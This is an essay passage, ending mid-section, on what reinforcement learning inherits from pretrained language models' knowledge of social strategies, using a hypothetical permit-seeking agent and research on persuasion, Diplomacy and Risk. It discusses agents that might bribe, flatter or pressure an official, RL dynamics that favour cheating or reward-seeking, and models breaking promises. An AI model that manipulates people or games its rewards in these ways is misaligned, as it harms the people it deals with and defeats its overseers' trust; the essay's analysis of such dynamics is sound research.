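# Knowing social strategies and carrying them out: what reinforcement learning inherits from pretrained language models

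## What it means to know a social strategy and to carry it out

A social strategy is a way of reaching a goal through other people: persuading them, bargaining with them, flattering or bribing them, or influencing the institution they belong to. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can describe all of these in detail because people have written so much about them. Developers then train these models further with reinforcement learning (RL), trial-and-error training that makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. It is unclear how much of a social strategy the models already have when RL begins.

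A Go program that starts from nothing and learns by playing against itself in a simulator cannot bribe a referee, however large the reward for winning, because its world contains only a board, stones and the legal moves. A language model starts RL after training on thousands of accounts of bribery in court reports, novels and anti-corruption manuals. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the general contrast in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. Earlier RL systems could start from scratch and learn new skills, whereas a language model's prior knowledge is strong enough for it to "sample reasonable rollouts" (make sensible attempts) from the start. When such a model improves, it is therefore hard to tell a new skill from an old one that training has activated, a problem that game-playing programs never raised.

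### From predicting text to earning rewards

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers train the model to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. The procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the sum of −log p(next token | all the text before it), which makes the actual next token more probable. The score depends only on how accurately the model predicts the text. A persuasive letter is therefore scored the same way as a weather report, and whether it persuaded its reader makes no difference. The resulting pretrained model, or base model, will continue any document. Given the opening of a novel about a corrupt mayor, it writes more of the novel.

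Instruction tuning turns a pretrained model into an assistant by training it further on requests paired with good answers, until it responds to a question instead of continuing with more questions. The model also picks up habits such as being courteous and refusing some requests.

In RL the model learns from its own attempts. Given a situation x, it samples a response y with probability π(y | x), where π, the "policy", is the model viewed as a way of choosing responses. A scoring rule assigns a reward R(x, y), and the training step makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A rollout is one complete attempt, such as a page of working on a maths problem or a whole negotiation, including the other side's replies. Only responses the model samples can earn a reward, so its starting repertoire matters a good deal. In practice the stages of training overlap. *Reinforcement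 Learning Meets Large Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) traces RL through pretraining, alignment and reasoning, and many instruction-tuned models have already been through RL with human preferences as the reward.

### An agent that needs a permit

Suppose a company asks a language model to get a city official to approve a building permit. The model can send emails, read the answers and file documents. It works as an agent, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines as something that acts, observes the effects and uses the feedback to adapt.

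If asked, the model could explain that officials deal faster with complete files, that some applicants appeal to a superior or to the press, that a gift can create a sense of obligation, and that bribing an official is a crime. This is descriptive knowledge, and a written exam would measure it well enough.

A model's disposition is its default readiness to use a strategy when nobody tells it how to proceed. In the permit example, an instruction-tuned assistant would probably file the forms, write a courteous email, wait, and write again. It might be able to write a chapter on obligation and gifts and still never act on it. Researchers who measure disposition usually call it "propensity". *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally contrasts what a system can do with what it "tends to do". *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026)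 gives an example close to the permit one. A system with high communication skills but a low tendency to manipulate is less likely to succeed at persuasion, because of that low tendency and not a lack of skill.

They also express the difference mathematically. For a capability, the standard model of test-taking puts the chance of success at σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the sharpness of the transition, and σ an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. More ability therefore never lowers the chance of success. For a propensity, they multiply two such curves, σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), and rescale the product so that it peaks at 1. Success is then likely only when θ, now the strength of the propensity, lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. They illustrate this with a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a 50% chance and $500 with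 a 1% chance, where both the reckless and the over-cautious choose badly. An applicant for a permit faces a similar problem, because the official ignores someone who insists too little and resists someone who insists too much.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested this on six families of models, pushing each model's propensities in both directions. Propensity and capability together predicted performance better than either alone. The four propensities they tested were a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion and a habit of answering beyond one's knowledge. They did not test manipulation or bribery, so applying their findings to the permit case is an extrapolation.

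Execution means carrying the strategy through against someone who responds. Suppose the official answers the first email by saying that the application is complicated. This could mean that a document is missing, a neighbour has objected, the official is busy this week, or the official is hinting that a favour would help. Each reading calls for a different reply, and some mistakes cannot be undone. For example, an improper offer to an honest official ends the application and may lead to prosecution. The agent has to choose a provisional reading, write a message that tests it, and revise the reading when the answer comes. It also has to remember in its seventh email what it promised in its second, and stop arguing once the official has agreed.

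A model's disposition can hide how well it executes a strategy, since a model that never tries flattery may be bad at it, or may be excellent at it but disinclined to use it. The obvious check is to tell the model to pursue the aim with a counterpart and count how often it succeeds. This prompted success rate, measured before any RL on the task, is probably the most useful single measure of how ready a strategy is, though it is sensitive to the prompt and to the counterpart (an agreeable chatbot playing an official may sign whatever it is given). *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, the possession of a capability, from performance, its successful manifestation. A low success rate shows poor performance but doesn't establish a lack of competence, because better instructions, worked examples or a little training may bring out an ability the model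 already had. Researchers call this process elicitation.

Descriptive knowledge and execution can also each occur without the other. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had a language model tune software in two settings and explain each step. When it adjusted a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, 72% of its actions improved the result but only 41% of its explanations matched the measurements. When it adjusted the training settings of a neural network, 90% of its explanations matched and 60% of its actions worked. In one case the model correctly diagnosed why training had become unstable and applied a textbook remedy, but the error rose from 0.77 to 1.17. An agent could fail with the official in the same way, by understanding why he is stalling but choosing the wrong response.

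*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) documents a similar "knowing-doing gap" in a gambling task, where the player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. Gemma2 27B, a fairly small model from Google, had to write out a standard rule for such choices, compute the values and then act on them. Its reasoning identified the right option in 89% of cases, but its actions did not reliably follow. Neither experiment involves another person, and Gemma2 is far behind current models. The experiments show that such a gap can exist, but they do not establish how large it is in social tasks.

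### Ryle's chess player and the psychology of practice

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave this distinction its usual form, "knowing that" versus "knowing how", in a 1945 lecture. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1946) imagines a clever chess player who gives a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and still plays badly. The right maxim may not occur to him when he needs it, or he may not see how it applies. Another maxim about when to apply maxims would not help, because he would have to apply that one intelligently too, and so on without end. Ryle's examples of know-how include cooking omelettes and persuading juries.

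Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, comes remarkably close to the permit. People influence those they deal with by teaching, punishment, bribery, mockery and persuasion, he writes, and "then modify their treatments in the light of the results produced". For Ryle a skilled performer is someone ready to detect and correct lapses, and to build on what worked. That is a fair description of what the agent would need between its first email and its seventh. (Ryle called a skill itself a complex of dispositions, which is a wider use of the word than the one above.)

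Most philosophers accepted Ryle's division until Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, argued that "knowing how" is a kind of "knowing that". On their view, knowing how to swim means knowing, of some way of swimming, that you could swim that way. The regress stops because people use facts without first thinking about them, as when they turn a doorknob to leave a room.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes a natural objection to the view that knowing how to do something is knowing a fact. An instructor points at a swimmer and truthfully tells a beginner that this is a way she could swim too. The beginner now knows that fact but still doesn't know how to swim. Stanley and Williamson answer that she doesn't grasp the fact in the way know-how requires, which they call a "practical mode of presentation". Glick (2015) argues in *Practical modes of presentation*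 that this cannot rescue the theory, and other critics suspect that it is know-how under another name. A review of Stanley's later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds a difficulty that applies to social strategies. In open-ended activities such as playing soccer or raising children, a person must decide on the spot what to do next and correct course midway, and it is hard to see how known facts could settle those decisions in advance.

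The dispute matters less for the permit than one might expect. Both camps accept that someone can know the relevant sentence and be unable to act on it. They disagree about whether to call what is missing a separate kind of knowledge or a practical grasp of the same fact. Defenders of the Stanley and Williamson view also allow that a practical grasp can take time and practice to acquire, so neither theory predicts how much training a language model would need.

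John Anderson proposed in 1982 that a skill begins as declarative knowledge, facts that a learner must recall and interpret step by step, which makes performance slow and error-prone. With practice, it becomes procedural knowledge, which the learner can use quickly without recalling the facts. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997) describe one way this happens. A learner first solves a new problem by analogy with a remembered example and, after enough repetitions, uses a general rule instead.

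Some of the evidence that two systems are at work comes from H.M., a patient who could form no new memories of facts after brain surgery. Over ten trials, he still got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror. But using the skill depended on a stated fact, which makes the evidence less clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that H.M. could not begin a trial until someone had told him again what the task was.

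Anderson's account can be compared to language models, with pretraining as the declarative stage and RL as the practice, and Yuan and colleagues use it as the model for their work on how RL combines old skills into new ones. But practice can be either drill or training, as Ryle distinguished them. Drill gives a circus seal its tricks, while training teaches a recruit to read maps and notice his own mistakes. A reward for approved permits could produce either result. If a single opening line happens to work on every simulated official, RL will reinforce that line, and the agent will be no better at reading an official who reacts differently.

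### When the words are the deed

Ryle's examples work because reciting and doing are different activities, as describing the crawl does not keep a swimmer afloat. With persuasion the two are harder to separate, since a language model both describes and acts by producing text. *KnowRL* (2025) states, as a technical convenience, that generating a response "is equivalent to taking an action". If a model is asked what a tactful applicant would write to a hesitant official, its answer, with a name added at the top, is the email. For a single message, there may be no gap between knowing a strategy and carrying it out.

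*Knowledge as Code* (2026) applies Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that to software. It describes code as the first medium in which know-how is both written down and executed by the machine that reads it. A persuasive email is also text that does something, but its effect depends on a reader who is free to ignore it. A model can therefore write the whole email without completing the exchange, which also requires the reader's response.

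The training text also makes the distinction harder to draw. It contains manuals on persuasion, but also examples of people persuading each other, in plays, interviews, courtroom transcripts, published letters and long arguments on internet forums. To predict a barrister's next question in a cross-examination, a model has to come up with something like that question, given everything the witness has said so far. This is closer to practice than to memorising maxims, and Ryle's stupid chess player had nothing like it. The coverage is surely uneven. Successful bribes, unlike public arguments, usually leave no transcript, so many of the examples of bribery a model has read will be fiction or evidence from cases that went wrong.

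This kind of practice is also limited because pretraining gives a model vast experience of making the next move in other people's conversations but almost none of continuing from a bad move of its own. In a transcript, the witness answers the question the barrister asked. Even if the model predicts a worse question, the witness's answer stays the same, and the model goes on predicting from the barrister's words. By the seventh email to the official, however, the agent has written half of the correspondence, including any mistakes in its second email.

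## The case that descriptive knowledge gives reinforcement learning a ready-made strategy

A model's lack of practice at live exchanges would matter much less if RL needed only a starting point and could supply the practice itself. On this view, pretraining has already done the hard part, which is finding strategies to try. A model that has read thousands of accounts of people winning over reluctant officials will sometimes try what those people did, and RL will make the successful attempts more common. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, state the general premise that RL on a language model "does not need to explore from scratch". However, their experiments concern a film quotation and a maths problem, and nobody seems to have made the whole argument for social strategies. This section reconstructs it from premises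 that different researchers defend separately.

### Only what the model tries can earn a reward

Many current RL methods have the model attempt the same task several times, then compare each attempt's reward with the group's average. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts to get a permit, where a permit earns 1 and anything else earns 0. If one attempt succeeds, the average is 1/16, so that attempt scores 15/16 above average and each of the others scores 1/16 below. Training makes the emails in the successful attempt more likely and those in the others slightly less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group.

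Reinforcement learning can't strengthen a strategy that the model never produces. As Li and Liu (2026) write in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, "no optimizer can amplify behaviors that are never generated or evaluated". In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) define "coverage" as the probability that a pretrained model puts on high-quality responses, and argue that coverage is both necessary and sufficient for later training to succeed. They also argue that next-token prediction pushes a model towards good coverage without anyone aiming for it. If that holds for social tasks, pretraining gives the model usable social strategies as a by-product of learning to predict text.

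Whether RL can reinforce a strategy depends on how often the model already uses it successfully. Suppose the model does so in one attempt in a thousand. The chance that a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6%. A run of 1,000 groups makes 16,000 attempts, so RL can reward the strategy about 16 times, and each reward makes the strategy a little more likely to appear again. If the success rate were one in a billion, the same run would produce an expected 0.000016 successes, and it would take about 60,000 such runs to expect one success.

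Clay and colleagues tested this directly by changing how often a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, produced a line from *Forrest Gump* before RL began. RL then rewarded the model only for the exact words. Extra training on the line raised the model's starting probability of producing it to 14.04%, and RL raised that to 98.7%. The unmodified model started at 0.48% and reached 10.0%. A third version, trained to avoid the line, started at zero and was still at zero after RL.

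In the middle result, a rate of 0.48% was evidently too low for RL to make the line common in a run of that length. This is somewhat surprising, because at that rate about 7% of groups of 16 would contain the line.

The same experiments include an important exception. On a competition maths problem that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 3.92% of the time, a reward for the right answer alone raised its success to 10.2%. Partial credit for intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%. The permit equivalent would be to reward the agent for getting any reply, then for learning what the official objects to, then for a meeting. That can build up a strategy the model would almost never complete by chance, but someone has to know the useful steps well enough to score them. (A version of the model trained to avoid the right answer stayed at zero even with partial credit.)

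### How far the starting probability carries

Many RL runs also charge the model for drifting away from its starting point, partly to keep its language fluent. The developer then maximises the average reward minus β × KL(q ‖ p₀). Here p₀ is the starting model, q is the trained one, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far q has moved from p₀, and β sets the price of moving. At the best possible q, shifting a little probability from one response to another must bring no gain, which requires R(x, y) − β log(q(y | x) / p₀(y | x)) to be the same for every response y. Rearranging gives

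q(y | x) = p₀(y | x) × exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new probability is the old one multiplied by an exponential in the reward. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this form back to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics.

Li and Liu express the formula for two competing responses in log-odds. Training adds the difference in reward, divided by β, to the pretrained model's log-odds. Suppose β is 0.1, the official approves any ordinary application 20% of the time, and the strategy always works. The reward advantage is 0.8, so training multiplies the strategy's odds by exp(8), or about 2,981. A strategy that starts with a probability of 0.001 ends at about 0.75, and one that starts at a billionth ends at about 0.000003.

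Here are both calculations for four starting probabilities, assuming a run of 1,000 groups of 16:

| Starting probability | Groups with at least one success | Expected successes at the starting rate | Optimum after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 56% | 800 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 16 | 0.75 |
| 0.00001 | 0.016% | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| 0.000000001 | 0.0000016% | 0.000016 | 0.000003 |

The last column depends on two strong assumptions, that the official's behaviour is fixed and that every ordinary application is equally good. The second has a large effect on the result. Suppose a fifth of the model's ordinary emails always work and the rest never do. The ordinary success rate is still 20%, but the good ordinary emails now earn the same reward as the clever strategy, so training multiplies the probability of both by the same factor. The clever strategy ends at a probability of about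 0.005 instead of 0.75, because a rare strategy takes over only when the model has no common way of doing equally well.

The formula also describes an optimum that training may not reach. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when β is small, a real model tends to collapse onto a few successful answers instead of spreading its probability as the formula prescribes. With β as small as 0.03, the formula raises the probability of the one-in-a-billion strategy above 99%, but the model would still have to produce it by chance before training could reinforce it.

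Some RL runs use no such penalty, and there the starting point matters in a different way. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* analyses a simple learner that chooses among a few options. Each update to an option is proportional to its advantage over the current average, multiplied by the probability of choosing it. Two equally good options therefore get unequal updates, and the one that starts ahead pulls further ahead, which Geodesic calls "rich-get-richer" dynamics. (With the penalty, the formula would keep their ratio constant.)

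In one of Geodesic's examples, doing a task honestly earns 0.8 on average and cheating earns 1. If cheating starts out rare enough, the learner first settles on honest work. It eventually switches to cheating, because in this model unlimited training always ends at the highest-reward option. But real training runs may stop before the switch, so the starting probabilities can determine which strategy the trained model uses. An agent that begins with careful paperwork might never discover that pressuring the official works better.

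Luck in the early samples can have a similar effect. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a small model 60 times from the same starting point, with 16 attempts per prompt, and let it choose its own rewards. Half the runs used one wording of the request for a score, and half used another. The runs ended up with very different personalities, from a lover of the universe to a party loyalist. Self-reward probably exaggerates the effect, since a change in the model also changes its scoring. Still, "about 16 chances" is an average, and a run that gets several of them early could turn out quite differently from one that gets them late.

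The most relevant experiment for an agent that must change its approach is in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026). A model has a key that usually works and a hammer to fall back on, and must decide when repeated failure justifies switching. The pretrained model switched to the hammer about as often as the examples in its training text. Where that text showed the switch often enough, RL improved the model's timing and closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the pretrained model and the best possible policy. Where the switch was rare, RL reduced the already small probability of using the hammer by a quarter to a half, because the key usually worked and training kept rewarding its use.

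This supports the ready-made view for social tactics that are common in text. People in novels and advice columns often stop arguing and start asking questions when a conversation goes badly, so a model should try that enough times for RL to refine it. A tactic that writers seldom show at the right moment could disappear in training, even if the model can explain it well.

### A written plan as the bridge

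So far the argument concerns behaviour in text the model has read. Descriptive knowledge is different, as Ryle's chess player shows, and a model needs some way to act on it. One obvious way is to reason in writing before replying. The model can write "find out what the official is worried about before asking for anything", a sentence much like those in the manuals it has read, and then write an email that follows that advice.

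If z is the plan and m is the messages that follow it, the probability of the whole attempt, for given replies from the official, is π(z | x) × π(m | x, z). Suppose the model comes up with a particular plan in 2% of attempts, and the plan gets the permit in 5% of the attempts that use it. The product is 0.001, the figure from the sampling example. A reward for a successful attempt raises both factors, so RL makes the model more likely to choose the plan (disposition) and better at following it (execution). In *Puria's Shortform*, a series of informal notes, Puria (2026) similarly claims that highly rewarded behaviours "both increase in skill, and reinforce their underlying motivation".

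Developers can also put the plan in the prompt instead of waiting for the 2%. This brings the first factor close to 1 and leaves a success rate of 5%, so more than half of all groups of 16 would contain a success. The prompted success rate is informative because it measures roughly the second factor alone.

Work on mathematics provides some evidence that a few words of planning can steer how a model solves a problem. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, had a language model write short prefixes that each named a way of solving a problem, with no calculations or answers. Each prefix started its own group of attempts. Combined with a rule that stopped any one method from dominating training, this approach beat strong alternatives by up to 13.4 percentage points. The finished system needs no prefix because the model proposes its own method. *Towards a Mechanistic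 Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, likewise links sudden gains in reasoning during RL to the point where a model masters the words it uses for planning.

A plan to solve a maths problem by symmetry stays good until the last line because the problem doesn't change in response to the solver, but the official's second email may ruin the agent's plan.

### Why one success may strengthen many behaviours

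Huang and colleagues also describe precisely how rewarding one attempt can affect others. Let Uᵢ be the direction in which the model's parameters must move to make attempt i more likely. If training rewards attempt j, the log-probability of attempt i changes by approximately η × Aⱼ × (Uᵢ · Uⱼ), where η is the size of the training step and Aⱼ is the reward signal. When the two directions are roughly the same, rewarding one attempt also makes the other more likely. Huang and colleagues define a strategy as a group of attempts whose probabilities rise and fall together in this way.

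They then checked whether such groups match what a person would call a method. On a standard set of maths problems, solutions that used the same method reinforced one another, while solutions that used different methods affected each other weakly or negatively. If social behaviour works like this, training on one successful email built on "find out what he is worried about" would also make the model more likely to use that strategy in emails to officials it has never dealt with.

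RL can also strengthen habits that nobody meant to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) shows that the change in a trait during RL follows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In the equation's simplest form, a trait's average level changes in proportion to the covariance between the trait and reproductive success. In RL, reward takes the place of reproductive success. The paper's estimates closely matched the trait changes in language models during group-based RL. If an agent's successful emails also happened to flatter the official, the agent would come to flatter more, whether or not the flattery helped.

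Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it across several RL set-ups. The paper focuses mainly on misaligned traits, which developers do not want, but the same pressures would determine whether RL picks up a broad social plan or a narrow trick. The variety of the training may be one of these pressures. *Physics of RL*, a toy model, leads to the hypothesis that more varied RL makes reward-seeking more likely, meaning that the model works out what will score well and does that. The same logic would apply to a plan such as "work out what this person wants, then offer it".

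Some simple arithmetic helps show why varied training would tend to favor general plans over narrow ones. If 16,000 attempts are spread evenly over 100 kinds of counterpart, each kind gets 160. An opening line that works on only one kind, and succeeds in one of every thousand attempts with that kind, would produce an average of 0.16 successes in the whole run. A general plan with the same success rate against every kind would produce 16. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives the same reason: "widely-applicable cognitive patterns get reinforced across more circumstances". Varied training is thus a partial answer to the worry that RL would just drill a lucky opening line into the agent.

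*Physics of RL* reports that varied training can make up for a low starting probability. The rarer the reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training must be before that reasoning becomes dominant, and this threshold is close to a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales. Varied training would therefore help a rarely used social plan considerably.

Experiments on real models have given mixed results. OpenAI reported on its alignment blog in 2026 that RL on realistic scenarios, aimed at beneficial traits, improved behaviour on dozens of tests, including some outside the training domains. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce an earlier finding by Apollo Research and OpenAI that RL makes models give more weight to their grader's preferences. The effect did not appear in Olmo 3, an open model. Rewarding a pattern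 in some situations can evidently strengthen it in many others, but it is still hard to predict which patterns will spread, and in which models.

### How good the first attempts have to be

This argument assumes that a model that can describe a strategy has a usable chance of executing it. A chance above zero may not be enough, because RL compares each attempt with the others in its group. Suppose the plan works 5% of the time, while the agent's usual courteous emails get the permit 30% of the time. The plan's few successes earn a reward, but overall it does worse than average. According to Geodesic's analysis, when several actions can follow from one way of thinking, training treats that way of thinking as if its reward were the average over those actions. The plan therefore becomes rarer with each training step, and RL must improve its execution enough to outperform the emails before the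 model stops trying it.

Defenders of the ready-made view can fairly reply that the interesting cases are those where courtesy fails. When an official ignores every ordinary email, 5% is a large advantage. Developers can also choose such officials for training, prompt the model directly to use the plan, or give partial credit for progress.

None of these measures helps much if the plan almost never works with a live counterpart, for instance because small mistakes accumulate from one email to the next. If the model writes a plan in 2% of attempts and that plan succeeds once in twenty million tries, the overall success rate is again one in a billion. The ready-made view therefore holds only if the gap between describing a plan and carrying it out is modest from the start, with something like one success in twenty tries.

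## The case that live execution is a separate skill

A success rate of one in twenty is hard to reach on a task that takes several emails. On the opposing view, a model that has only read about winning over officials will succeed far less often than that, because conducting a live exchange requires abilities that aren't needed to describe one. RL would then have to build the skill, and the strategy's fame would help very little.

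Two research groups defend the central premise in work on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want, and to use it. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) object that most tests only require a model to predict what a character will do, whereas people also use theory of mind to plan how to change someone's mind. In *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) separate predicting a partner's behaviour from adapting to it, and argue that neither implies the other. Several older open models could predict that an opponent would keep playing Rock, yet still chose Rock, Paper and Scissors about equally. Both arguments are about how to test models, and nobody seems to have extended them to what RL inherits from pretrained models, so the rest of the case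 is a reconstruction.

### What a live exchange demands

A chapter on persuasion only has to be right about officials in general. The agent that wants a permit has to be right about this official, while he is reacting to it. Moore and colleagues break live persuasion into steps such as inferring what the other person may not know, designing questions, and judging when the answers are sufficient. For the permit, a fuller list would be:

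- Find out what the official believes and wants. He may think, wrongly, that the neighbour can veto the building. Courtesy won't help until the agent discovers that belief.
- Decide when to ask and when to act. Every question uses up some of his patience, but acting too early means acting on a guess. The agent has to judge whether it already knows enough.
- Hold information back. In the persuasion game that Moore and colleagues designed, the target chooses the persuader's proposal after learning two particular facts, but a rival proposal after learning everything. A model that always answers fully would lose, however well it understood the facts.
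- Notice that a tactic is failing. Officials seldom announce that flattery annoys them. The only sign may be a shorter reply or an extra day of silence, and either could just mean that he is busy.
- Recover. The agent has to repair the damage in a conversation that still contains the email that caused it.
- Stay consistent. If the second email said that the owner was in no hurry, the sixth can't plead urgency.

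How hard this is depends a lot on the official, who may volunteer his worry in the first reply. The target in the persuasion game answers questions truthfully but never volunteers anything. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in a follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, that this may disadvantage persuaders who rely on cooperative cues.

### How mistakes compound

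Suppose an exchange has n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins everything. If mistakes are independent, the whole exchange succeeds with probability pⁿ. Here is what that means for the RL run from the previous section, with 1,000 groups of 16 attempts:

| Steps | Reliability per step | Whole exchange succeeds | Groups with at least one success | Expected successes in the run |
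| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 80% | 26% | 99% | 4,194 |
| 6 | 50% | 1.6% | 22% | 250 |
| 20 | 80% | 1.2% | 17% | 184 |
| 20 | 50% | about 1 in a million | 0.0015% | 0.015 |

If an agent gets each step right half the time, RL has plenty of successes to reward in six-step exchanges and almost none in twenty-step ones, even though the agent knows the strategy equally well in both. To succeed in 5% of exchanges, the agent would need to get each step right about 61% of the time over six steps and 86% over twenty.

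The formula is too pessimistic because it assumes that no mistake is ever repaired. If the agent notices and repairs half its mistakes, a step that would have gone right 50% of the time ends up right 75% of the time. Over twenty steps, the chance of success rises from about one in a million to about one in 315. In a long exchange, noticing and recovering from mistakes therefore matter more than anything else on the list, and they are also what is most likely to be missing from a written account of a strategy.

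The assumption that steps succeed or fail independently is also questionable. If the agent reads half of all officials perfectly and misreads the other half completely, its average reliability per step is 50%, but it gets the permit half the time, more often than it would if the steps were independent. A language model also tends to imitate its own earlier messages, so one incoherent email makes another more likely.

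By these calculations, both views depend on the prompted success rate. Defenders of the ready-made view expect it to be a few per cent or more, which would give RL some successful attempts to strengthen. Defenders of the separate-skill view expect almost no successes in long exchanges with an uncooperative counterpart, so RL would have too little to learn from unless training included partial credit or easier officials.

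The success rate needs to be compared with chance. In the persuasion game, a persuader with no social skill who reveals six random draws from the nine facts, with repeats allowed, wins about 7.5% of the time, which is already more than one in twenty. RL could reward these wins, but rewarding lucky disclosures does little to teach a model to ask questions first. The useful rate counts only the successes that the strategy produced.

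### What written accounts leave out

A model could learn to describe strategies well from text without learning to execute them from the same text. One explanation is selection in what people write down. Suppose a tactic works one time in five, and people write up nine in ten of the successes but only one in ten of the failures. Out of 100 uses, the written record holds 18 successes and 8 failures, so the tactic appears to work 69% of the time. I invented these figures, but the direction of the bias is hard to doubt. Sales manuals concentrate on deals that closed, and a negotiation that trailed off after three emails usually stays in somebody's inbox. An agent could have learned from these missing cases what early trouble looks like.

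Written accounts also tend to leave out how the writer read the other person. Someone who writes "take all the time you need" may have sensed irritation in the last reply or may just be polite, and the record usually doesn't show which. Novels are an exception, because they often say what a character is thinking. But the novelist also decides what the other character is thinking, and therefore whether the first character's guess is right.

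### People who could negotiate but not explain how

People learning to negotiate show a similar split between doing and explaining. *Learning Negotiation Skills* (Nadler, Thompson and Van Boven, 2003) compared four kinds of training with learning from experience alone. Trainees studied principles, received information about the other side's interests, compared cases to find what they had in common, or watched skilled negotiators. Those who compared cases or watched negotiators reached better deals than the group that learned only from experience. The other two training groups did not differ significantly from any other group.

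The observers improved the most, yet they were the least able to state the principles behind their improvement. Participants also wrote essays about the task. The understanding they showed in these essays strongly predicted their performance in the group that compared cases, but predicted it poorly in the other groups.

This is decent evidence that how well people negotiate can differ from how well they explain what they do. It is weaker evidence against teaching principles, because the group that studied them was not significantly worse than the observers either. The result could also count against the separate-skill view, because the observers learned by watching, and a language model has read far more negotiations than anyone has watched. A defender of that view would reply that the observers could draw on a lifetime of live conversation, which a pretrained model lacks.

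### Cicero and the systems that followed

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory. They negotiate in private, make promises they can break, and then all move at once. Cicero, a system from Meta, was the first AI to play the game at human level. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that Cicero's average score over 40 online games was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents.

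Cicero's strategy came from a planning component separate from its language model. The planner predicted what each player would do, then chose Cicero's moves using estimates of each position's value learned through RL in self-play. It passed the language model an "intent", meaning a set of planned moves for Cicero and the message's recipient. The language model turned the intent into a message, such as a request for support into Bulgaria. The planner recomputed the intent after every message sent or received, and filters discarded messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or revealed too much. Bakhtin and colleagues write that intents "relieved the dialogue model" of most of the work of learning which moves were legal and useful.

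RL alone would not have been enough either. In earlier work on Diplomacy without dialogue, an agent trained purely by self-play played badly in games with several humans because it had learned conventions they didn't share. Cicero's planner therefore included a penalty for departing from human play, similar to the KL penalty in the previous section.

The training data also illustrates the problem of the missing reading. Meta's team had nearly 13 million messages from human games, but no record of what each sender was planning. Players' later moves were an unreliable guide, since a player might have lied or changed plans. So the team trained another model to infer the intent behind each message and added the results to the data. Experts then rated messages in 126 game situations. They judged 37% to be notably high quality when the language model received intents, and 29% when it saw the board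 and the conversation but no intents. The intents improved the messages, though the model could evidently do a fair amount without them.

Even with a planner, Cicero did only some of the things listed above. It considered dialogue in terms of the current turn's moves and did not model how a message might affect a relationship later. Intents also gave it little control over asking questions or revealing information strategically. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) concludes that Cicero can win most games but has not mastered communication and persuasion.

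Later language models have played Diplomacy without such a planner. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) gave more than a dozen general-purpose models a written description of the board and let them negotiate and move. None had special training for the game, and even models with 24 billion parameters, small by current standards, finished whole games. The surrounding software listed the legal moves and kept a record of alliances and a private diary, which gave the models some help in staying consistent. The four models whose promises were tracked broke between 35% and 51% of them on average. Because Diplomacy rewards betrayal, that figure includes both deliberate betrayals and promises the models forgot.

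*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) poses a stronger challenge to the separate-skill view. It simplifies the conquest game Risk to reduce the spatial reasoning and make dealing with other players matter more. Four players each have a secret objective, see only part of the map and negotiate in private. From the same 82 starting positions, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6% of its games and human players won 41.5%, a difference that chance could easily explain. A mixed pool of six models averaged 22%. On a larger set of positions, barring an agent from negotiating cut the pool's win rate from 22.2% to 12.3%, so negotiation did matter.

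So a current model can compete in a long exchange of offers, promises and betrayals without a separate planner. But both Gemini and the humans were playing against AI opponents, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model handles people. Gemini's training also included much more than predicting text, so it is impossible to tell how much of the ability came from pretraining.

### The reply that a prompt can fix it

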